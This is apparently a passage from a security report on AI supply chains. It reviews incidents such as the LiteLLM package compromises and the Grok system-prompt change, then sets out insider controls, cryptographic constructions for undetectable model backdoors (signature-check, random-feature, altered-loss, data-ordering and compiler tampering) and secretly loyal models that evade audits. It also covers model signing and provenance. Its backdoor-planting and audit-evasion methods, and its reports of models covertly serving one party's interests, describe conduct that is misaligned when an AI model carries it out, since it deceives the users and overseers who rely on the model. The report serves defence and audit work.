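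It's harder to say what difference the office laptop would have made. The attacker couldn't have approved the release with the engineers' tokens alone. But they also had the owner's powers, and might have been able to remove the approval rule as they had removed others. The company had relaxed the rule to release bug fixes more often, so users would have waited longer for fixes under the stricter process.

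The new protections against password theft didn't help, because the attacker no longer needed the publishing password. The attacker controlled the publishing pipeline through authorized accounts, and the pipeline supplied its own credentials and signature. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), a blog post from Mozilla.ai, which makes a gateway that competes with LiteLLM, had recommended publishing only through such a pipeline. It claimed that "a compromised developer account cannot be used to publish a malicious package" this way. That is true if the account can't change the pipeline or start a release, but the LiteLLM attacker had accounts that could do both.

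IT-Administrator reports that the company's official source code for version 1.107.0 didn't contain the malware. A user who compared the package with that source could have found the difference, though few people check every update this way. The signature would have shown only that the company's pipeline had signed the files. In November the company replaced its stored signing key with keyless signing, which leaves no long-term key to steal. Keyless signing wouldn't have prevented the October release if the attacker could still make the pipeline sign files.

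A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the malicious version 27 minutes after it appeared. PyPI blocked it 77 minutes later, and the affected Docker images were available for about two and a half hours in total. Docker users were at risk this time, unlike in March, because the attacker controlled the pipeline that built the images, but customers who used the company's private registry were not at risk.

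The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version from PyPI. As with the Transformers downloads, this is not the number of victims. Help Net Security cites a figure of about 23 million LiteLLM downloads a week, an average of about 237,000 every 104 minutes, so the malicious version accounted for perhaps a fifth of the usual number. Many of the other downloads probably came from systems set to install an older version.

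The company said the attacker was looking for "upstream inference API tokens", the keys that let a program use a commercial AI model and bill the key's owner (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*). The Vanguard USA reports that within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which models the credentials could run. Microsoft's analysis, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026), also describes the attack as credential theft. A malicious gateway could in principle rewrite the prompts and answers that pass through it, but none of these accounts reports that this one did.

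### Attacks from other positions

Attackers can also reach a developer's users without taking over any of the developer's accounts. In December 2022, PyTorch's developers warned people who had installed its daily test version for Linux between 25 and 30 December. That version needed a component called torchtriton, which the developers kept in their own repository. Somebody had uploaded a malicious package with the same name to the public repository PyPI, and the installer gave PyPI priority. The developers confirmed that the package collected files and information about the computer and sent them out. The uploader reportedly claimed to be doing security research, but this is unproven. The stable version of PyTorch was unaffected, and the developers renamed the component.

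A larger campaign in May 2026 included a package from the French AI company Mistral. According to LiteLLM's notice, researchers at Aikido Security found malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, an index of JavaScript software, and two on PyPI on 11 May. One of those two was version 2.4.6 of Mistral's Python library, which customers use to send requests to Mistral's models and which doesn't contain the models. LiteLLM told its users that their credentials were safe because its gateway contacts Mistral directly without loading the library.

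In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training. Online posts had alleged that the sabotage affected more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those figures seriously exaggerated and said that its commercial products and large language models were unaffected. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), though the lawsuit doesn't prove the accusation.

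In May 2025, somebody with an operator's powers changed the behaviour of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI confirmed that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt early on 14 May, directing it to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company said the change had bypassed its usual review, but didn't name the person responsible or explain the motive. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and monitor answers around the clock.

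Of these six incidents, only the change to Grok is known to have altered a released AI model's output to the public. The two LiteLLM releases and the PyTorch package collected credentials or private files, and LiteLLM discussed the Mistral package as a possible threat to credentials. ByteDance confirmed interference with training but said its products were not affected.

Credential theft may be more common because it makes money sooner and requires no knowledge of machine learning. It's also easier to discover than a small change to a model's weights, because investigators can analyze a malicious program and see which files it reads. The incidents show that attackers can get the access needed to alter a model, but they give little indication of how often anyone has done so.

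### Requiring a second person

The company's software may be unable to distinguish an engineer from a thief using the engineer's token. Controls against dishonest staff therefore also restrict outsiders who steal staff accounts. Two-person approval, for example, requires a second employee to confirm a change to the training code, a release or a system prompt.

The protection depends on how hard it is to get the second approval after getting the first:

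P(both) = P(first) × P(second, given the first)

Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of stealing any one engineer's token. If the thefts are independent, the chance of stealing two engineers' tokens is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But if the attacker can use the first account to steal the second token, the chance of getting both may be close to 5%. In the October attack, the attacker used the owner's token to get both engineers' tokens, so the rule requiring two people to approve gave little protection. A physical device makes the approvals more independent, because somebody has to be in the office to use it.

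The approvals take up staff time and delay urgent repairs. A reviewer may also approve changes without reading them properly, particularly if there are many. Training code can run to thousands of lines, and a reviewer who checks it may still miss a problem in the data.

### Limiting powers and separating builds

Least privilege means giving each person and program only the permissions needed for its work. A labeller doesn't need to read the model's weights, and a program that proposes code changes doesn't need permission to override the rules protecting the code. The developer has to keep these permissions up to date, though, and narrow ones regularly stop staff from doing legitimate work. That creates pressure to grant broad temporary permissions, which a company can easily forget to withdraw.

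Isolated builds apply the same principle to software. If the security scanner runs in an environment with no publishing credentials, a malicious scanner can't steal them. The insurer could likewise sort letters, train the classifier and publish new versions on separate systems. It would then have to maintain more systems and pass files between them. Anyone allowed to release new versions could still release a bad one.

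### Fixing the versions of dependencies

A developer can pin a dependency by telling the installer to use one exact version instead of the newest. Users who had pinned LiteLLM to an older version avoided both malicious releases. Pinning to a hash of the code is safer than pinning to a tag, because attackers can change what a tag points to, as they did with Trivy. Dholakia and Jaff planned to pin components by hash and to wait before adopting any new version.

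Waiting a day before installing new package versions would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM releases, which PyPI blocked after 40 and 104 minutes. The same wait would delay security fixes, and version pins that nobody updates can leave users exposed for months. Developers can exempt urgent security fixes from the wait, but somebody then has to check each one. Waiting also works only if somebody else finds the malware before the wait ends.

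### Vetting staff and checking their work

Companies can check the backgrounds of people who handle training data or weights. Such checks may find a false identity or a past conviction, but they can't predict whether an honest employee will later become angry, take a bribe or give in to threats. They also cost money and intrude on privacy. A lab might accept these drawbacks for the few engineers who can change its most important model, but would find it harder to vet thousands of temporary labellers thoroughly.

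Checking the work itself is often more practical. Suppose a dishonest clerk mislabels 20 of the insurer's 20,000 letters, and a second clerk relabels a random 10% of them. The chance that the second clerk sees at least one of the 20 is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

But the second clerk will see only two of them on average. If honest clerks disagree on 5% of letters, the 2,000 relabelled letters will produce about 100 ordinary disagreements. The insurer would have to look for a pattern, such as one clerk repeatedly making the same mistake on letters with the same footer. Relabelling every letter would give it ten times as many examples to compare, at about twice the original labelling cost.

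### Keeping records that insiders can't change

Developers need a record of who changed the data, code and weights, and the people listed in it shouldn't be able to delete it. After the October attacker deleted the pipeline's records, investigators had fewer logs to work from, Help Net Security reports. A developer can send each entry immediately to a separate system where the engineering team can't edit old entries. This won't prevent a bad release by itself, but it can shorten the investigation and help the developer decide which earlier models to distrust.

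Logs can also create a new risk if they contain passwords. In March 2026, an unrelated fault in one of LiteLLM's logging features could record users' credentials in a form that anyone with access to the logs could read. Developers can't delete secrets from a permanent log, so they have to remove them before writing each entry. They also have to pay somebody to read the logs, or at least to investigate automatic warnings.

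### Protection against theft and against tampering

The most detailed public guidance on protecting models from insiders, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), is mainly about theft. This report for the research organisation RAND identifies 38 ways to attack the systems that hold a model's weights. It defines five levels of security, from protection against amateurs (level 1) to protection against the most capable states' highest-priority operations (level 5). Level 3 is meant to withstand criminal groups and insiders. The report recommends keeping the weights on a small number of closely controlled systems, reducing the number of people with access, and running a programme to detect insider threats.

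Many of these measures also make tampering harder, because fewer people have access to the weights. But some protect only against copying. A limit on how fast data can leave a building would slow down a thief stealing a very large file of weights. It would not stop an employee from changing the file in place or adding 250 documents to the training data. Protection against tampering also has to cover the labels, data and training code, which many more people may handle than the finished weights.

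Leading developers' public safety policies have also emphasised preventing the theft of model weights. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, it described two-person authorisation for access to model weights and limits on outgoing data. The standard did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders who already had access to the systems that process the weights. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set its security levels mainly by how well they prevent the theft of weights.

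Anthropic's February 2026 roadmap sets a goal of keeping central records of all critical development work and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. Anthropic presents this as a public goal, not a binding commitment. Such records could reveal an employee who changed the training code without permission, but they would be less useful for catching one who tampered with code they were authorised to write.

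## What a dishonest trainer can hide in a model

Good internal records help a developer catch a dishonest employee, but they don't help a customer if the developer is dishonest or an intruder controls its systems. Suppose the insurer sends its 20,000 letters to an outside firm, which trains the classifier and hands over the finished model. The insurer can read the weights and test the model on letters it kept back, but a backdoored model would pass that test.

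*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a firm to train a model that approves loans. The firm adds a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, then sells this service to applicants. The paper proves that, under common cryptographic assumptions, the bank has no practical way to detect some backdoors of this kind.

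### A backdoor that only the key holder can use

In the simplest version, the firm picks a secret string of n bits and divides the numbers in the input into n groups. It adds a small circuit that counts the non-negative numbers in each group and checks that the count is odd or even, as that group's bit of the secret string requires. If every group passes, the circuit overrides the model's answer. For a string of 100 random bits, the chance that a given input passes is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. But the firm can make any input pass by changing the sign of at most one number in each group.

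Anyone who reads the network can find the secret string and use the backdoor too. A digital signature solves this problem for the attacker, because it uses two keys. The signing key makes signatures, while the verification key, vk, can only check them. The firm puts vk in the model and keeps the signing key. It treats each input as a message w, a bit y that sets the answer the attacker wants, and a space σ for the signature. If h is the ordinary model, the backdoored model h̃ computes:

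h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y) under vk

h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise

The attacker has to fit the signature into the input. A signature typically has at least several hundred bits, which would fit easily into tiny variations in a scanned page but not into a short typed letter.

A customer who can only query the model can't find any input on which h̃ and h differ, because that input would contain a forged signature. Like most of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The construction works on any classifier and doesn't require the training data. Seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones, whereas anybody who saw the yellow square on Gu and colleagues' stop sign could copy it.

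A customer who reads the weights still can't produce a valid signature, but may notice the part of the network that checks signatures. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues didn't try to hide this part in their general construction. They showed that some signature checks fit into four layers, so adding one to a network with at least four layers doesn't make it deeper. The check does add units, which the customer might notice by comparing the network with the agreed design.

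Fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor either. The paper shows how to protect any network by running three copies of it and taking a majority vote. A small change to one weight can affect only one copy, so the output stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero, and fine-tuning changes nothing. A customer would soon notice that fine-tuning had no effect, so an attacker would do better to protect only the signature check.

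### When the customer can read the weights

To hide a backdoor from someone who can read every weight, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues used much simpler networks. One training method, Random Fourier Features, fills a single hidden layer with random numbers and trains only the final weights wᵢ. The classifier computes

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

where each gᵢ is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution and each bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. A dishonest trainer picks a secret vector s and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·s is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn:

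cos(2π(gᵢ·(x + s) + bᵢ)) ≈ −cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Every term changes sign, so the classifier reverses its answer. Without s, telling these numbers from ordinary random ones is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers can't solve these problems efficiently. The paper gives a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of max(0, ·) units, based on the difficulty of sparse PCA, which means finding a weak pattern in a few coordinates of noisy data.

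The trainer uses the agreed data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who co-wrote the paper, compared the danger to Dual_EC_DRBG, a widely used random-number generator that turned out to have a backdoor (IEEE Spectrum, *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm*).

These networks are far simpler than the ones companies deploy. The backdoor is also easy to copy, since subtracting an ordinary input from its triggered version gives s. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that people without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor in the cosine construction provides, so the dishonest trainer gains little from it.

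One backdoor construction works on deep networks, but only if the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n numbers into m, the inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, and the later layers don't stretch or shrink distances too much. The trainer plants a secret vector z so that x and x + z produce almost the same output, however different the two inputs are. Without z, finding such a pair is infeasible under standard assumptions.

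No test can reliably identify the tampered network, even with unlimited computing time. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, the guarantee depends on √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For 10,000 numbers compressed into 100, this is 0.1, so a tester shown an honest or a tampered network with equal probability would guess correctly at most about 55% of the time.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, studied models closer to those people download. They added a weak pattern to some weights in the final layers of trained image classifiers and masked it with random noise. The attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on CIFAR-10, and three existing detectors did little better than chance. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which a customer with a good reference model might notice.

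The proof shows that no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from the same model with only noise added. A customer who has the original weights can therefore tell that somebody changed them, but not whether the change includes a backdoor. Like most results of this kind, the proof describes what happens as networks grow, and doesn't give the time detection would take for a model of a particular size.

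### Certifying robustness

Undetectable backdoors make it harder to certify that a model resists adversarial examples. Suppose somebody invents a training method that produces classifiers with no adversarial examples. If a dishonest trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in one of them, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored classifier from the robust one, even though every input to it has an adversarial example. A certifier who examines only the finished model has to treat the two alike, and so either approves a vulnerable model or rejects a robust one.

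The signature construction creates this problem for every training method if the certifier can only query the model. If the certifier can read the weights, the proof by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues covers only the two kinds of random network they studied.

A customer could instead ask the firm for cryptographic proof that it ran an agreed training program on agreed data. The customer would also have to supply the random numbers, or get several independent parties to generate them together. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training. The proof is also of little use to a customer who hired the firm for its expertise and can't specify the right program in advance.

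### Language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extended the idea to language models by using obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can tell how it works. Bogdanov and colleagues consider the obfuscation this requires far from practical. Even the honest models in that construction contain obfuscated circuits, so a customer could avoid the problem by refusing any model that contains them.

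Another backdoor method builds cryptographic operations into the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), nobody without the key can feasibly trigger the backdoor, even after reading the weights, but the method doesn't fully hide that the backdoor exists.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an outsider who can only poison labelled data can't get this kind of protection. Suppose 5,000 labelled examples are enough to teach a model which inputs contain the trigger. A defender with as many examples can then run the same training procedure to learn the trigger. The attacker can't avoid this by choosing a trigger too complicated to learn from examples, because the model couldn't learn it either.

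Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fitted this argument. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker and defender succeeded together as they got more data, but neither did better than chance when it was a long random key.

But the defender needs examples that contain the trigger, and often has none until somebody uses the backdoor. The proof also doesn't apply to a corrupt trainer, who can edit the weights or choose the random numbers as well as poison the data.

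### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer may be able to neutralise a backdoor that nobody can detect. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggested running the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the answers. This works if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor, and if the right answer rarely changes between similar inputs. A trainer who knows how much noise the customer will add can design a backdoor that needs a larger change.

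Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, add that the trainer can corrupt the answers for every input close to a chosen one without noticeably reducing overall accuracy. As an alternative, they propose asking the model about random inputs and combining its answers to work out the one the customer needs.

They illustrate this with a program that does arithmetic but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. Suppose it works modulo 100, so that 99 + 1 gives 0, and a customer wants 30 + 45. The customer draws a random number, say 17, and asks for 30 + 17 and 45 − 17. If the answers are 47 and 28, the customer asks for 47 + 28 and gets 75. An error planted in the program's answer to 30 + 45 has no effect, because the customer never asks for it. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so if the customer repeats this with many random numbers, the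 majority result is almost certain to be right.

For machine learning, the paper proves that such methods work when the right answers approximately follow a linear function, a polynomial, or one of a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. The customer doesn't have to trust the model, but does have to know that the real task has this structure. Sorting letters into claims and complaints probably lacks it, so the insurer couldn't use these methods. The paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models.

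### When a defender can recognise the trigger

A defender may also be able to catch the trigger when it arrives, which is easier than searching a model for it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an ordinary function f from some class and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
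3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ on at most a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to work out which.

The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it could make defence impossible. A defender with unlimited computing time can win almost every time when ε is much smaller than 1/V, where V is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender uses the suspect function's answers on random inputs to train several new functions, then checks whether most of them agree with the suspect function on the input in question. V generally grows with the number of weights, so for a large neural network the guarantee covers only backdoors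 that affect a tiny share of inputs.

If secure obfuscation is possible, an attacker can hide a trigger in a general computer circuit so well that no defender with realistic limits on computing time can recognise it. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, are much easier to defend. If all inputs are equally likely, an answer that comes after 30 questions applies to only one input in 2³⁰, or about a billion. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, a random input therefore has less than a one-in-a-million chance of needing 30 or more questions. A defender can reject inputs that need unusually many.

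Ordinary neural networks can simulate circuits, so the impossibility result shows that no efficient defence works for every possible network. It leaves open whether defenders can protect the networks that normal training produces.

### Changes that leave the data clean

An auditor who examines only the training data would miss a backdoor that the trainer planted through random numbers or edited weights. The trainer can also plant one by altering the loss, the order of the examples, the architecture or the compiler.

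With an altered loss, the training code can create poisoned examples as it runs. Instead of L(θ; x, y), it minimises

L(θ; x, y) + c · L(θ; x + trigger, t)

where t is the attacker's chosen answer and c sets how much weight it gets. The code adds the trigger to a letter in memory, uses the altered copy and discards it. Choudhary and colleagues describe such attacks, known as blind backdoors, as an option for someone who controls training. An auditor would find 20,000 correctly labelled letters and no trigger. Reading the training code could reveal the extra term, and each training step might take about twice as long.

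Changing the order of the data can change the model because each training step starts from the result of the previous one. For example, a model might have a single weight w that starts at 0, with the loss (w − y)²/2 and a step size of 0.5. Training on y = 1 and then y = 0 moves w to 0.5 and then to 0.25. In the reverse order, w stays at 0 and then moves to 0.5.

A trainer could therefore look for batches of genuine letters whose combined gradient resembles that of a poisoned letter. There are about 10¹⁰² ways to choose 32 letters from 20,000, but the trainer can try only a tiny fraction of them and may not find a close match. The data audit wouldn't reveal this, since every letter is genuine and correctly labelled. An auditor would need a reliable record of the order in which the letters were used in training, or a random order that the trainer didn't choose.

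The trainer can also build the trigger check into the architecture, as a fixed calculation that runs beside the ordinary layers. The parity check described earlier could take this form. If the check has no trainable weights, the insurer could erase all the model's weights and retrain it on trusted letters without removing the backdoor. The check doesn't depend on the data, so a data audit can't find it, but someone who compares the model's code with the intended design might.

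Before deployment, engineers often use a compiler to translate a model into a program for a particular type of processor. A tampered compiler can insert a check for a backdoor's trigger into that program, even if the data, training code, architecture and saved weights are all clean. Tests before compilation would not detect the backdoor, and tests afterwards could miss it unless they included the trigger. The insurer could recompile the model with a trusted copy of the same compiler and compare the two programs, but this works only if the compiler produces identical output each time.

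### Models that secretly favour someone

In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues define a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without its operators, auditors or users being told. The actor, called the principal, might be a government or an executive at an AI company. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* specifies that someone must have intentionally caused the loyalty.

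The simplest hidden loyalty resembles an ordinary backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues imagine a firm that trains a fraud detector for the US tax authority and secretly makes it approve certain people's returns. A model with a broader loyalty to someone would decide when and how to help them.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models between these extremes. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen 2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, to encourage users to take extreme and harmful actions that would benefit one politician. The models were supposed to do this only when a user already showed extreme views favouring that politician.

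In new test conversations that met the condition, the behaviour appeared about 70% of the time at every model size. It appeared at most 2.5% of the time when the user lacked such views, and at most 1% for other politicians. The training data included conversations in which the model refused to help in similar but wrong situations. Without them, the 7-billion-weight model showed the behaviour in 22% of conversations with the wrong condition and 19% with the wrong politician.

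The researchers then tested five ways of questioning the models, collecting 30 answers for each method and model. Auditors who didn't know the politician's name detected nothing, even when they knew what kind of user activated the behaviour. When they knew the name, their highest detection rate was 17%. Without the name, an automated auditor called Petri also couldn't reliably distinguish the altered models from the originals.

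Checking the training data worked better. A language model that rated conversations for suspicious content could pick out poisoned ones even when they made up about 3% of the data, though less precisely than when they made up more of it. This would help a developer check data from a contractor, but it wouldn't protect a customer whose dishonest trainer decides which data to show.

A deployed model has also shown undisclosed favouritism, though this was not clearly a planted loyalty. Kwon and colleagues report that the model systematically looked up one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to a LessWrong post on the same research agenda, xAI acknowledged the behaviour and attributed it to information the model had about its origin. If that explanation is right, nobody planted the behaviour, and it doesn't meet Forethought's definition.

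Models may also favour someone because of an ordinary instruction. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) gave eight leading models the same facts about a company's investments but told them in different trials that they reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. The 5,757 trials suggest that the models acted to serve the chief executive's personal incentives. Someone who finds favouritism when auditing a model would therefore still have to work out whether somebody trained the model to show it.

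Much more serious outcomes are still hypothetical. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* summarises a scenario by Davidson (2026) in which secretly loyal systems take over AI research, tamper with training so that their successors share the loyalty, and eventually seize power for their principal. The models that Lamerton and Roger built only answered users in conversation and played no part in training other models.

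## Checking where a model came from

A buyer who can't find a backdoor by examining a model can still ask for evidence of its history. Four kinds of record can supply this evidence, and together they give the model's provenance, a verifiable account of who made it, how, and from what.

| Record | What a user can learn from it | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hash | Whether the bytes have changed | Who chose those bytes |
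| Digital signature | Which key holder approved them | How the key holder made them |
| Build attestation | Which process made them, from which inputs | Whether the inputs were safe |
| Bill of materials | Which models, datasets and software went in | Whether the list is true and complete |

The insurer's base model could carry all four from the lab that trained it to the engineer who downloads it.

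### One signature for the whole repository

When the lab has finished training, it hashes every file it is about to publish. Under the OpenSSF Model Signing specification, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, presented for the Open Source Security Foundation, the lab puts these hashes into one list, called a manifest, and signs the list. For files F₁ to Fₙ and a hash function H, the signature is

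σ = Sign(signing key, [name₁: H(F₁), … , nameₙ: H(Fₙ)])

The lab publishes σ and the manifest in a separate file beside the model. The insurer's engineer hashes the downloaded files, compares the results with the manifest, and checks σ with the lab's verification key. If anyone has changed a single byte of a listed file, the check fails.

The manifest can cover the configuration, tokenizer and templates as well as the weights, but many publishers sign only some of these. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that evades partial signing by changing the templates and metadata. Signing the whole release, and verifying it when the model runs, would stop the attack. The paper says publishers on open hubs rarely do this because they treat templates as code that people will want to edit.

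Large models also take a while to hash, since the usual method processes a file in order and each step depends on the result of the last. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, report up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, which has about 1.6 billion weights. If each weight takes four bytes, a 131-gigabyte model would take about nine minutes at the same speed. That delay is acceptable for a single check after a download, but some recommendations call for repeated checks. Google (2025) recommends verifying a model when somebody uploads it, selects it for deployment or starts another training run from it. Gan and Ghodsi would ideally check before every use, to catch an insider who has altered the stored copy. Their program hashes blocks of the model in parallel on the graphics processor and combines the results. It ran up to 269 times faster than their baseline on an ordinary processor.

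### Which key to trust

An attacker can sign a tampered model with their own key, and the signature will be valid, so the engineer has to know in advance whose signature to expect.

The specification allows ordinary keys and company certificates, but its developers recommend Sigstore, a free signing service. The lab's release engineer logs in through an identity provider, such as the company's email system. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a short-lived certificate that ties a new key to that login. The engineer signs the manifest, and a public log called Rekor records the signing. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that the user's software then checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry.

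The user still has to supply the name of the expected signer. IBM tells users of its Granite models to look for an ibm.com address that it uses for signing. An address is easier to recognise than a key, but someone who takes over the account behind it can sign too.

It also matters where the insurer's engineer found the address. If they copied it from the model's page on the hub, a thief with the hub password could have changed the address, the model and the signature together. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* has users download the company's certificate from its server. This is safer if the model came from somewhere else, but less so if it came from NVIDIA's own catalogue. In *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, Dholakia recommended taking LiteLLM's verification key from one version of its source code, pinned by hash. The insurer could also write the expected signer into its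 contract with a supplier, or at least save the address the first time and investigate if it changes.

The public log mostly helps publishers. A lab that monitors the log can spot a signature that someone else made in the lab's name, though by then some users may have accepted the files.

Hubs can do most of this work for people. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Google's data-science site Kaggle signs each model during upload, under the uploader's Kaggle identity, then verifies the signature and displays the result, all without the uploader noticing. But this relies on Kaggle's own login system to identify the signer, so a thief with an uploader's password would automatically get a valid signature. The signature also can't show what happened to the model between training and upload.

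### How the files were made

A build attestation is a signed statement identifying the process and inputs that produced a set of files. For the insurer's base model, it might list the hashes of the weights and the dataset, the version of the training code, and the platform that ran the training.

How far such a statement can be trusted depends on who could have faked it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades this for ordinary software, and its build levels apply to training roughly as follows.

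| Build level | Requirement for software | Equivalent for a training run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A record of the build exists | The lab lists the code, data and base model it used |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | The training platform signs, so an engineer can't rewrite the record later |
| 3 | Builds can't affect each other or reach the signing key | Malicious training code can't forge the record of its own run |

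The levels suit software builds better than model training. Building a program may take minutes on one machine, while training a large model can take weeks on thousands, with crashes, restarts and adjustments by hand. A lab that wants level 3 has to bring all of that under the platform's control. The levels also apply only to the record of how a model was made, so a lab could reach level 3 while training on a dataset full of planted documents.

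Models also go through more stages than most programs do. Somebody might attest that one model is a compressed version of another, or that a model reached a certain score on a test. In OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the group behind the specification, says that the current format holds one statement per file, so a long chain of changes could leave a model with dozens of signature files. His group wants to put all the statements in one file. Its first idea was to put each statement on its own line, but somebody could then delete a line, such as a poor test result, and the rest would still look valid.

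### What went in

A bill of materials lists what went into a piece of software or a model. Two software formats for these lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, now also cover AI. SPDX 3.0 has separate profiles for models and datasets, with fields for details such as a model's training and limitations, and it can record which datasets a model was trained on. CycloneDX treats a model as another component, with a model card attached for its data, parameters and test results.

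An accurate bill of materials is most useful after something goes wrong. If researchers find that a public dataset contained poisoned data, everyone with a bill of materials can look up which of their models used it. Maruseac describes a tool, GUAC, that could run this search across a whole company and also generate the bills of materials automatically from signed attestations.

Most published models don't come with enough information to check where they came from. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automatic tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100. Every bill of materials had the basic structure, but only 39% named any dataset and 25% gave training settings. These figures overstate how well the models are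 documented, because the tool gives points for filling in a field whether or not the entry is true. A dataset's name also doesn't identify the version that the lab downloaded, and no bill of materials would list an individual poisoned comment in a web crawl.

### Who signs, and who checks

Some large publishers now sign their models. NVIDIA says it has signed everything it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. Cohere announced in *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) that it had signed all its Command models on Hugging Face, and IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models* reports the same for all Granite 4.0 checkpoints there. Maruseac named NVIDIA's catalogue and Kaggle as hubs that had adopted signing by July 2026. He listed adoption by other hubs, by frameworks such as PyTorch and by tools that download models for the user as work still to do. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine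 Learning Models* (2025) found that PyTorch Hub, which fetches models from GitHub, did no automatic integrity checks.

There seems to be no public count of how many people verify a model's signature before using it. Two studies of AI coding agents give a hint. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) had six models install research software that came with various signs of trustworthiness, some valid and some forged. None of them ever ran a verification command, and the more expensive models were no better. *Nothing Breaks* (2026) looked at 9,659 changes that AI agents had made to the automation that tests and releases software. Only 23 mentioned a signature verifier. Both studies are about software rather than models, and about agents rather than people, so they can't give a rate for the insurer's engineer. But I would be surprised if

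 people checked much more often, given that verification takes extra steps and nearly always succeeds.

Hubs and frameworks could change this by checking signatures automatically. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which included Hugging Face, found that making signatures mandatory increased their number, that dedicated tools improved their quality, and that people who started signing tended to continue. If PyTorch refused to load a model with a bad signature, users would be protected even if they didn't know about the check.

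### A swapped file, a hijacked release and poisoned data

Suppose a stranger takes over the lab's abandoned account name and uploads a different model. The files no longer match the lab's manifest, and the stranger can't sign a new one in the lab's name, so an engineer who verifies the model will catch the swap. The stranger's best option is to upload the model unsigned. Software that verifies signatures only when it finds them would accept that model, so the engineer's software has to reject unsigned models from a publisher that normally signs.

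The hijacked release of October 2026 would have passed a signature check, because LiteLLM's own pipeline signed it. A build attestation might have exposed the attack, since its record of the build's inputs could have listed the attacker's lookalike repository. That would have worked only if the platform recorded code fetched during the build and a user compared the record with the official source. LiteLLM had announced plans for such attestations after the March attack.

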